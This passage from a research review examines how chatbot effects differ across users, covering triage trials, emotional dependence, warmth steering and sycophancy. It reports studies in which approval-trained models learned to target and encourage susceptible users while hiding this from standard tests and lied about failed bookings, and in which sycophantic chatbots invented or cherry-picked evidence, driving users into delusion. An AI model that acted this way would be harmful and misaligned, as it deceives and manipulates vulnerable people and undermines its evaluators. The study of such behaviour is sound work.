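Wording seems to matter more when people want help with writing. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) translated real Chinese requests into English of varying quality and gave 5,000 versions to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes, but poorly organised requests with a limited vocabulary got replies with similar weaknesses. Improving one aspect of the English by one point on a four-point scale raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five, so going from the bottom of the scale to the top would add 0.12 to 0.42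 points.

A language model graded the replies, and its scores correlated at 0.55 with human scores, so the estimates are approximate. The researchers looked only at the first reply. A user with poor English might eventually reach an equally good result, but would have to do more work.

Larger models will not necessarily treat people more equally. *DischargeSim* (2025) tested how models explain things to simulated patients leaving hospital. Most models gave better responses to patients with high health literacy. Within the Qwen family, the gap tended to be wider in larger models (r = 0.80), although with so few models this could be chance (p = 0.053).

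Mental health advice also varies with who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) reports an audit in which 41 models received the same clinical information from a clinician, a family caregiver, or the person with the problem. Many gave clinicians something like a professional consultation and gave lay users simpler advice with more caveats. A patient who has learned to write like a clinician might therefore get a fuller answer.

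A chatbot is sometimes right to treat users differently. Kempermann and colleagues found that advice which was safe in general could be unsafe for a vulnerable person, and a chatbot can't take that into account if it treats everybody alike. A simpler answer may also be more useful than a fuller one to a patient who is exhausted and upset. The unequal treatment that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found is harder to defend, because the right answer to an exam question doesn't depend on who is asking.

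### When training rewards approval

Chatbots can also learn to treat users differently because training rewards it. Many chatbots let users rate replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and developers can use these ratings for training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what would happen if a few users approved of harmful replies.

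In the main test, simulated users brought personal problems to a chatbot therapist, such as the temptation to take drugs. Some were susceptible users, who gave a thumbs up to replies that encouraged what they already wanted to do. Their background information implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others were independent and approved of sound advice. The researchers collected ratings of replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained the model on those ratings, and repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

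Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this when the susceptible users' backgrounds did not explicitly describe them as gullible.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose that sound advice pleases 80% of independent users and 20% of susceptible ones, and that encouragement does the reverse. With 2% of users susceptible, the average approval rates will be

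sound advice for everyone: 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 20% = 78.8%

encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 20% + 0.02 × 80% = 21.2%

whatever each user prefers: 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 80% = 80%.

Targeting the susceptible users raises approval by only 1.2 percentage points, but training that maximises approval will still favour it. A company that watched only its average rating would see a slight improvement. A journalist or safety researcher who tried the chatbot would probably see only the good advice.

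Standard tests did not detect the problem. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with people. Williams and colleagues then mixed ordinary safety data into the training. This improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful replies from the training data worked somewhat better. In a separate test involving travel bookings, though, the model trained on filtered data stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking people out of booking.

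The researchers used small models and simulated users, and they designed the susceptible users to reward bad advice. Their experiment shows that this kind of training can lead a model to target susceptible users, not that any commercial chatbot does so. It also shows that critical distance could protect people even if it doesn't help them spot bad advice, because a model might never give a harmful reply to users who seem likely to question it.

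### What people do with the advice

In many conversations in Bean and colleagues' trial, the model mentioned the right condition but the user left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so users' own judgement added very little. Better medical knowledge would presumably have helped, but a chatbot could also make the choice easier by stating clearly which possibility is the most dangerous.

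Users differed in how critically they treated the model's answers. Two people seem to have treated the model like a person, and one explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another user held back some symptoms and used them later to check the model's suggestions. This clearly took critical thinking, but it is risky because a model with fewer facts is more likely to be wrong. In a scenario about kidney stones, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, and the user steered it to the right conclusion.

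People also liked the chatbots more than the results justified. Participants who had used GPT-4o were worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions, yet they were more willing to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, looked at this last step on its own. In March 2024 they gave 600 people in Germany without professional medical training a real patient's description of their symptoms. Participants judged whether it called for emergency care, a doctor's appointment or self-care. They then read advice that the researchers had obtained from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker that takes users through a series of questions, and judged again. Participants did not write prompts, so their prompting skill could not affect the results.

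The share of correct judgements rose from 53.2% to 64.5% after people read Ada's advice. It stayed about the same after they read ChatGPT's, at 54.8% before and 54.2% after. Most people kept their first judgement whichever advice they read. Of the 50 who changed their minds after reading ChatGPT's advice, 39 decided that the problem was more urgent than they had first thought.

That extra caution meant that fewer people in the ChatGPT group chose self-care when it was the right choice. Their share fell from 16.3% before the advice to 8.1% afterwards, while the Ada group's rose from 13.1% to 36.9%. More people recognised emergencies after reading ChatGPT's advice, 90.9% compared with 68.2%, but there were too few such cases to rule out chance. Unlike the participants in Britain, these people mostly erred on the side of caution to begin with. Whether a cautious chatbot helps may therefore depend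 on the problem and on the mistake people would have made without it.

The trial doesn't show why Ada's advice worked better. It may have been more accurate, or people may have found it easier to use. Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people as they used one of the two systems, and their remarks somewhat support the second explanation. Several liked Ada's figures, such as how many people in a hundred with the same symptoms have a certain injury. One person complained that ChatGPT used technical terms "without knowing who he's talking to". Another had been fairly sure that a problem wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. When the advice confused people, they tended to decide to see a doctor soon, which is usually safe.

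Some interviewees found ChatGPT convincing because it replied to them personally. One said it was "as if you were talking to a real person". A personal tone isn't evidence that the advice is right, so people who judge advice this way have little protection against wrong advice from a friendly chatbot.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports a very small comparison of how physicians and lay people judge answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patients' questions. The five physicians found clear differences between the three chatbots. The ten lay people, whose average age was about 25, rated all three favourably and hardly distinguished between them. They also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians considered them more complete and accurate. If this pattern holds more widely, unskilled users have to choose between answers they can understand and more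 complete ones.

### Stronger models and more skilled users

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models they tested are now old. Newer models do well on written cases. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies in an earlier test, but *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reported that six newer models gave acceptable advice in 81.8% of responses to cases from that test. The scores also depended on the format of the question. One change of format lowered Claude Opus's accuracy by 9.2 points and changed GPT-5.4's by less than one.

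But the older models already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they had all the facts, so a newer model has little room to improve there. It would have to do better in the conversation, by asking about missing symptoms and making sure the user notices the most important part of the reply. Written cases can't test this, and even when Bean and colleagues had language models play the patients, the models got better results than real people did. Breda and colleagues' trial suggests that at least the questioning can improve a great deal without a stronger model. Researchers would have to repeat the British trial with current models and a new control group to find out whether people now make better decisions with a chatbot than without one.

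Testing the hypothesis about skill would also mean comparing a chatbot's effect on experienced and inexperienced users. Bean and colleagues asked participants about their education, English, internet use, medical expertise and experience with language models, but they used the answers to test whether these factors could have confounded the results.

Kopka and colleagues recorded similar traits, but their main analysis included only which system's advice people had read and whether they were judging before or after reading it. Their sample was also not ideal for testing whether those traits matter. Participants were about 31 on average, more than half had a degree, and only 43 of the 299 people who read ChatGPT's advice had never used a language model.

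## Emotional effects over weeks of use

Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache usually makes one decision, but people who use chatbots for emotional support often come back night after night. A difference between users that hardly matters in the first conversation could become important after a month, or fade as the novelty wears off.

### How a small difference could grow

Suppose two men move to the same city for work, know nobody there, and start telling a chatbot about their day. One treats it as a diary that answers back, while the other feels that it understands him. When the second man quarrels with his sister, he tells the chatbot his side of the story, it agrees with him, and he doesn't call her. The next time he is upset, he has one fewer person to call, and he remembers that the chatbot helped. Over time he relies on it more, sees less of other people, and starts to think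 of it as a friend, so it becomes less likely that anyone will tell him he was wrong about his sister.

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, propose a similar explanation for why the same software helps some people and harms others. They interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who were in romantic relationships with AI, and concluded that a chatbot intensifies whatever emotional state its user is already in. One woman, four months into her relationship, had been afraid that the platform would take her partner away. The AI replied, in part, "As you exist, so do I commit myself." The reply may have calmed her, but only the company running the platform could keep that promise. Although interviews like these can suggest an explanation, they can't test it.

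Whether a difference grows depends on how much of it carries over from one week to the next. If two users start g points apart on some measure, and the gap is multiplied by b every week, then after n weeks it will be

g × bⁿ.

With b = 1.1, a gap of 1 point grows to 1.5 after four weeks and to 11.9 after half a year. With b = 0.9, it shrinks to 0.7 after four weeks and almost disappears after half a year. Most trials last about a month, and at that point the two cases still look fairly similar.

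The available figures suggest that gaps between users in emotional dependence and loneliness usually shrink. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. A one-unit gap between two people in emotional dependence after the first week shrank, on average, to 0.76 units by the end. A one-unit gap in loneliness at the start shrank to 0.88. Part of this shrinkage occurs because some people's first scores are unusually high by chance and fall at the next measurement. Because these are averages, a small group's dependence could also have kept growing.

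The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who had been one standard deviation above average in how intensively they used chatbots were about 0.43 standard deviations above average at the second survey, other things being equal. By then 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI, and the most intensive users had been the least likely to stop. Heavy use therefore tended to last, but the gap between heavy and light users did not widen. There was also some sign of the spiral, because people who used chatbots mainly for companionship used them more intensively a year later than people who had started at the same intensity for other reasons.

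Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also examined whether chatbot use displaced human contact. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing (β = 0.14 to 0.15). Multiplying the two coefficients suggests that a user one standard deviation above average in intensity would have wellbeing only about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route. Even that small difference may not be an effect of the chatbot, because the researchers measured chatbot use and time with others in the same survey. A person whose friends have moved away, for example, may well talk to a chatbot more.

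The evidence that use changes people's beliefs about AI is stronger, because it comes from random assignment. In the British trial of warmer and colder chatbots, Kirk and colleagues asked people weekly whether their AI seemed more like a tool or a friend. On a 100-point scale, those with a warm version placed it about 14 points closer to "friend" than those with a cold one. This gap was there after the first week and did not widen significantly, so if a chatbot makes people less critical of it, much of the damage may happen in the first few days. Belief that AI is conscious seems to take longer to change. It was about 5 points higher after a month with a warm version, but a single conversation had no detectable effect on it a month later.

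### Who fared worse with ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, combining three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything the person liked). They then examined which traits were associated with worse outcomes at the end, controlling for each person's earlier score on the same outcome. Each coefficient in the table is the difference in the outcome associated with one more unit of the trait.

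| Trait | When measured | Worse outcome | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to become attached to others | At the start | Loneliness | 0.11 |
| Avoiding one's own emotions | At the start | Loneliness | 0.07 |
| Past use of companion chatbots | At the start | Emotional dependence on AI | 0.12 |
| | | Problematic use of AI | 0.04 |
| Trust in the AI | At the end | Emotional dependence on AI | 0.13 |
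| | | Problematic use of AI | 0.05 |

These traits predicted worse outcomes, but because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, they are not proven moderators of its effects. The analyses were also exploratory. The researchers examined many traits and perceptions and picked out the significant associations, some of which are probably due to chance.

Trust is the trait closest to a lack of critical distance, and it had the largest coefficient for dependence. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the study measured it only at the end. It is therefore unclear whether people became dependent because they trusted ChatGPT or came to trust it because they depended on it.

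Past use of companion chatbots was associated with more dependence. This fits poorly with the hypothesis that skill protects users, since many questionnaires would count such use as experience with AI. Fang and colleagues suggest that people may carry habits over from one chatbot to another. Alternatively, people prone to dependence may be more likely to try a companion chatbot. Neither explanation has much to do with whether someone understands how a language model works, which is another reason not to treat hours of use as a measure of skill.

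One result comes closer to showing cause and effect because the researchers randomly assigned each voice user a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. People whose chatbot had an opposite-gender voice ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it. This suggests that the effect of a particular voice depends on the user's gender, which would make gender a moderator. But this analysis was also exploratory, and it compared one voice with another rather than with having no chatbot.

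In the trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. Participants decided how long to talk beyond the required minimum, so loneliness may have led to longer conversations rather than the other way round. The trial also provides little evidence about very heavy use, because participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. After the first week, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most people were hardly dependent.

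### Wanting the AI more while liking it less

In most experiments on warm and cold chatbots, researchers instruct the model to be friendly or formal, but users can undo this by asking the chatbot to behave differently. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by using a steering vector, which changes the model's internal workings instead of its instructions.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before it produces the next word. The researchers collected about 16,000 examples that paired a warm, relationship-seeking reply with a cold, formal one. They used these to train a list of numbers, v, that makes warm replies more likely when added to the activations at one layer, and cold replies more likely when subtracted. The model's activations h then become

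h + λv,

where λ sets the strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at λ = 1 it is very warm, and at λ = −1 it is very cold. The researchers used five settings from −1 to 1 on Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model. When they simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its manner, versions with strong steering barely changed.

Steering affected sycophancy as well as warmth. Scores on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, though the trial used a narrower range of λ. Participants with a warm version probably also had one that agreed with them more, so the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement.

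The 2,028 people in the main trial resembled the British population in age, gender and race. The researchers gave them a warmer or colder version and also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British politics for five to ten minutes each weekday.

At first, people rated the warm versions about 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth conversation the advantage had fallen to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and got used to the cold ones. But people who used the warm versions were sadder when the week's conversations ended, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. These effects peaked at λ = 0.5 rather than at full strength. Commercial models may not be far from that peak, since the researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as λ = 0.28.

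Wellbeing did not improve to match. The warm and cold groups had the same average emotional health at the end, with a difference of 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). This interval rules out all but a tiny average effect, but a minority of users could still have been harmed.

People who discussed their emotions ended up very slightly worse off than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. In a separate trial, the researchers had 1,506 people hold just one conversation. People who had talked about their emotions for a month were about as well off as this group, while those who had talked about politics were a little better off. This suggests that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than did harm, although the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

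The two big trials' results on emotional conversations seem to conflict. In the British trial, these conversations increased people's reliance on the AI, but Fang and colleagues found less emotional dependence among people assigned to personal topics than among those who could talk about anything. However, the comparison groups differed. People who could choose their own topics were free to talk about their feelings whenever they were upset, while the British comparison group discussed topics such as housing policy, which people rarely bring up when they want comfort. The studies also used different measures of reliance. One partly covered acting on the AI's advice, and the other covered distress at being without the chatbot.

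Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each person's liking for the AI and wanting of it rose or fell over the month. They measured wanting by people's sadness when the week's conversations ended. Liking and wanting both rose in 45.2% of people and both fell in 18.1%. In 13.8%, liking rose while wanting fell. The remaining 23.0% came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction.

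The researchers then used a figure from medicine, the number needed to harm, to express how much the conditions of the trial affected this pattern. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more of them, on average, to have the bad outcome:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk in the comparison group).

For example, if the risk rises from 20% to 25%, the number is 1/0.05 = 20. The last column of the table gives approximate percentages derived from the reported numbers and odds ratios.

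| Exposure | Comparison group | Number needed to harm | Share with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm versions | Cold versions | 23 | 25% against 21% |
| Emotional topics | Political topics | 23 | 25% against 21% |
| Warm versions and emotional topics | Cold versions and political topics | 11 | 27% against 18% |

Every comparison group used AI, so these numbers don't mean that one chatbot user in 23, or one in 11, comes to harm. Even the cold, political chatbot produced the pattern in nearly a fifth of people. Two separate increases in risk of 1/23 add up to about 1/11.5, which is almost the same as 1/11, so the figure of 11 does not show that warmth and emotional topics make each other worse.

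The first figure is also quite uncertain. It rests on a one-sided test for an increase (p = 0.025). The corresponding 95% interval runs from a number needed to harm of about 12 to no difference between the warm and cold versions.

"Harm" is a strong word for what the researchers counted. They classified people by whether liking and wanting went up or down, regardless of how much, although they also checked the effect of using larger changes. Someone who found the conversations slightly duller each week and was a bit sad when they ended would have the same profile as someone who had become obsessed. Most of the average rise in sadness came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access to the AI, and a little sadness at the end of something is normal. The profile does not show clinical harm, such as a depressive episode or use so heavy that a person stopped going to work.

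Increased wanting and decreased liking also occurred together less often than expected by chance. Wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 41.1%. If the two were unrelated, both would happen in 28% of people (0.682 × 0.411), but in the trial both happened in 23.0%. The size of this group is therefore no evidence that a distinct type of user is prone to dependency. The differences between conditions are better evidence that something about the chatbot matters.

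However, they do not show which users are at risk. Before the trial, Kirk and colleagues asked people what they wanted an ideal AI to be like and whether relationships between people and AI were acceptable. Based on the answers, they classed 44% of people as "Sceptics" and 56% as "Enthusiasts". This scepticism is close to critical distance, though it is not the same as checking a chatbot's answers. In their main analyses, the researchers controlled for the grouping to confirm that it did not account for their results. Comparing the effect of warmth on the two groups would have tested whether scepticism is a moderator.

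### Trials that found no difference between users

Two trials tested for differences between users and found none. The first, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the chatbot made no significant difference to loneliness, social health or relationships.

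The researchers then divided the 78 people who had used Replika into 31 vulnerable participants and 47 others, based on their mental health conditions, loneliness, social health, self-esteem and neuroticism at the start. The vulnerable group did not report a larger impact on their social lives (p = 0.40), but this comparison could hide harm because it measured the size of the impact and not whether it was good or bad. Participants rated the chatbot's effect from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), and the researchers counted how far each answer was from the neutral score of 4, so answers of 2 and 6 both scored 2. If Replika had harmed every vulnerable participant and helped everyone else to the same degree, this test would have found no difference.

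The groups were also small, with 31 people in one and 47 in the other. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.65 standard deviations or more. That is larger than the average benefit of most mental health chatbots, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. This comparison included only people in the chatbot group. The researchers found no difference among the people who played word games either, but they did not test whether the chatbot's effect varied with vulnerability.

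Guingrich and Graziano did find that people who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike. Those who did were much more likely to think it had improved their relationships (a correlation of 0.71 on the last day), but seeing it as humanlike had no significant association with scores on a separate questionnaire about social health. If these people had less critical distance, it made them feel that the chatbot had helped, without any sign that it had. An evaluation based only on whether users thought they had benefited would have counted this as a success.

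The trial also gives some reason to doubt that companion chatbots are generally addictive. Four weeks after it ended, only 14 of the 65 chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using Replika, while 40 of the 65 people who had played word games had kept playing them.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the other null result. The researchers studied 486 American students from two universities and a community college, giving some an app called Flourish for six weeks and putting the rest on a waiting list. The app includes a chatbot that checks how users feel, talks with them and suggests activities such as complimenting a friend or going for a walk. By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings and less loneliness than those on the waiting list, but no less depression, anxiety or stress. Two of the researchers worked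 for the company that makes Flourish, and a third owned shares in it.

After correction for multiple tests, the benefits did not vary significantly with demographics or with students' initial mental health. Unlike the Replika result, this was a proper test of moderation, because it compared students with and without the app. But with about 350 students answering the final survey, the trial could have missed sizeable differences. If a trait split those students into equal halves, the effects in the two halves would have had to differ by roughly 0.6 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Adjusting for students' starting scores would lower that figure, and correcting for multiple tests would raise it.

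The app's average effect on positive feelings in the last week was 0.33 standard deviations. Even if nearly all the benefit had gone to half the students, with one half gaining 0.63 and the other 0.03, the trial might well have reported no moderation. The trial gives better evidence against very large differences, such as a strong benefit for some students and a serious decline for others, if the groups were similar in size.

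Even a much larger version of this trial would not have tested the hypothesis about skill, because age, sex and mental health don't measure AI literacy or critical distance. The students were also mostly women of about 20, many of them taking psychology courses. Flourish may also take less skill to use than an ordinary chatbot. Its makers designed it to start the conversation, suggest what to do next and send people back to their friends, so a user who doesn't know what to ask for can still benefit.

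### Do therapy chatbots work better for some people?

Trials of chatbots built for therapy have mostly tested whether they work at all. The best-known trial tested Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues recruited 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder through advertisements on Meta's platforms, and randomly assigned them to Therabot or a waiting list (*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, 2025). The Therabot group improved more in depression, anxiety and disordered eating (*Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, Psychiatric News, 2025).

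The review *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out that people in the Therabot trial's eating disorder group were at high risk but had not yet developed an eating disorder, although Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) described participants as having a diagnosis. Therabot reduced this high-risk group's concerns about weight over eight weeks. That is promising for prevention, but it is weaker evidence that the chatbot would help someone who is already seriously ill and may be much better at concealing the problem.

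Dartmouth also reported that participants trusted Therabot about as much as people trust a mental health professional. Trust can help in therapy, since patients are unlikely to follow advice from someone they distrust. But among the ChatGPT users Fang and colleagues studied, greater trust was associated with greater dependence. Trust is presumably good for a user when the chatbot deserves it, so a trust score is hard to interpret without some measure of how good the advice was.

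The main results for Therabot are averages for people with each condition, so they do not show whether it worked better for people who had already been in therapy or who knew more about AI. Both seem plausible. Someone who has had cognitive behavioural therapy might recognise an exercise and do it properly, or find it repetitive and give up.

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a therapy chatbot with an ordinary one. They recruited 185 English-speaking adults, mostly from North America, and analyzed data from 147. One group had nine sessions over three weeks with ChatMind, an app that guides people through a short therapy focused on finding solutions. A second group had nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and a third got no chatbot.

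Depression scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind, and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT, than with no chatbot. Both differences are smaller than the 3.3 points that researchers commonly treat as the smallest improvement a patient would notice. Neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety, wellbeing or scores on a second depression questionnaire.

ChatMind did not do significantly better than ChatGPT on any measure. If structured questions make up for a lack of skill, the therapy app might be expected to do better, at least among inexperienced users. But the trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile average difference in either direction. On the main depression scale, the 95% interval ran from 0.46 standard deviations in favour of ChatMind to 0.39 in favour of ChatGPT.

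Kuta and colleagues did not test whether earlier therapy or AI literacy changed the effect of either chatbot. They excluded anyone who was receiving psychiatric treatment, so the trial could not show how such people would have fared. They asked participants how they felt about AI, on a scale from enthusiastic to negative, but used the answers only to predict who would finish the sessions and the study, not who would benefit. People with more positive attitudes were more likely to complete the final survey. Attitude would have been a poor substitute for literacy anyway, because Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it.

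Reviews that pool many trials do not show which users benefit. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.49 standard deviations in trials of up to four weeks, 0.61 in trials of five to eight weeks and 0.78 in longer ones. Only three trials lasted longer than eight weeks, and the differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the benefit fades after the first month. The review also compared trials by their participants' average age and by the proportion who were women, but such comparisons cannot reveal which people within a trial benefited. For example, if a chatbot helped no one over 60 but every trial had a similar mix of ages, the comparison would not detect it.

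## When skill helps users and when it does not

The belief that skill protects users rests on an argument with three steps:

1. Skilled users notice when a chatbot is wrong or is flattering them.
2. When they notice, they give the reply less weight.
3. Giving it less weight keeps them from harm.

AI literacy lessons and warning labels depend on users noticing a chatbot's bad replies, discounting them, and escaping harm as a result. Each step can fail. If a skilled user notices 70% of the bad replies, discounts 70% of those she notices, and escapes harm from 70% of those she discounts, her skill protects her from only 34% of the bad replies (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

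### Noticing mistakes

To notice mistakes, people need some sense of which answers to doubt. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 Americans worked on 20 logic problems from the US law school entrance exam with ChatGPT's help. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5 right. An earlier sample working without AI averaged 9.5. ChatGPT on its own scored 13.7, so the participants' judgement slightly lowered the result.

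Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each problem. Their ratings averaged 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong, a difference too small for anyone to use in deciding which answers to check. Few people did much checking. Aalto University's news release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, reports that most people rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per problem. Often they copied in the question and accepted the answer.

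People who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more, but the correlation was only 0.21, so self-rated understanding accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Participants also rated their understanding after doing the problems, and people who think highly of their knowledge probably think highly of their scores too. One of the researchers therefore went too far in concluding in the news release that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

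Two other self-ratings, of critical appraisal and practical use of AI, were not significantly related to overestimation, and none of the three predicted how many problems people solved. Self-ratings do not measure skill well, so these results are not good evidence against the first step of the argument.

A second experiment offered 452 people a bonus for accurate estimates and found the same overconfidence. The size of this overconfidence, however, depends on the model. GPT-4o, the version of ChatGPT used in the first experiment, got about a third of the problems wrong. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, so equally optimistic estimates would now be more accurate, but people would also get less practice at spotting the mistakes that remain.

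### Can a perfect reasoner see through flattery?

Flattery can be harder to notice than an error, because each agreeable reply may be reasonable on its own. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether even a perfectly rational person would recognize it, using simulated conversations between a chatbot and an ideal Bayesian reasoner. This simulated user changes her mind exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given what she assumes about its source.

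In their example, the user wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. They are safe, but she starts out thinking that both are equally likely. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60% chance that she will say so.
2. The chatbot finds two pieces of evidence, such as news reports. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
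3. The chatbot mentions one piece of evidence. With probability π it is sycophantic and chooses whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief.

She updates by Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is

new odds of danger = old odds of danger × P(reply if dangerous) / P(reply if safe).

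If she assumes the chatbot is impartial, each report of danger multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5, and each report of safety divides them by 1.5. Twelve more reports of danger than of safety are enough to make her over 99% certain, since 1.5¹² is about 130. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy and counted how often she became that certain within 100 rounds.

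This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. With one that was always sycophantic, it happened half the time, because the user became certain of whichever opinion she had voiced first. Even a sycophancy rate (π) of 0.1 made it significantly more frequent, and the researchers cite an estimated sycophancy rate of 50% to 70% for leading models.

Preventing the chatbot from lying helped, but did not solve the problem. Suppose the chatbot is always sycophantic but must choose between two real reports. If the user says vaccines are dangerous, she will hear of danger unless both reports point to safety, which means 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If she says they are safe, she will hear of danger only when both reports point to danger, which is 16% of the time (0.4²). Once she is more than about 71% sure of danger, most of what she hears will confirm it. A few unlucky reports early on can take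 her past that point, after which the chatbot can mislead her without lying.

The researchers then gave the user some AI literacy. She now knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but had to work out how often as she went along. Suppose she has worked out that half its replies are sycophantic and that it may invent evidence. After she voices a fear, a report of danger has a probability of 0.8 if vaccines are dangerous (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) and 0.7 if they are safe (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4). The report therefore multiplies the odds she gives to vaccines being dangerous by only 0.8/0.7 = 1.14, instead of 1.5. If the chatbot contradicts her, she can be sure that it isn't flattering her, so she can give that reply full weight.

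The table shows the levels of sycophancy at which the user became falsely certain significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

| | User assumes it is impartial | User knows it may flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot may invent evidence | π of 0.1 and above | π from 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Chatbot reports only real evidence | π of 0.1 and above | π of 0.2 and above |

When a chatbot that could invent evidence flattered the informed user most of the time, she noticed and stopped learning from what it said, so she stayed unsure instead of becoming deluded. A chatbot that used only real evidence misled her more often than one that could invent it, probably because flattery is harder to detect when the chatbot only selects true facts.

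The informed user was still much less likely than the uninformed user to become certain of something false, at every level of sycophancy. Probability theory also limits her risk. If she starts with even odds and makes correct assumptions about the chatbot, she will become 99% certain of something false in at most about 1 conversation in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. The uninformed user's risk can be as high as one in two. But as Chandra and colleagues point out, even a very small increase in risk affects many people when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

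The paper treats the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could do. That is reasonable for people who get all their information from the chatbot. But the simulated user can't call a doctor or ask her sister, and checking with somebody else is a large part of critical distance. The simulation shows that discounting a chatbot's replies is not always enough to protect people, but it doesn't test what happens when people check those replies elsewhere.

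### Noticing flattery and believing it anyway

Real people don't always discount flattery when they notice it. Chandra and colleagues mention two users whose conversations The New York Times reported on. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice and cut ties with his family. Allan Brooks believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering them but continued to spiral into delusion. In other research they cite, some people who detected flattery took the chatbot less seriously, but others didn't mind it. One said the chatbot was manipulating you, "just not in a bad way".

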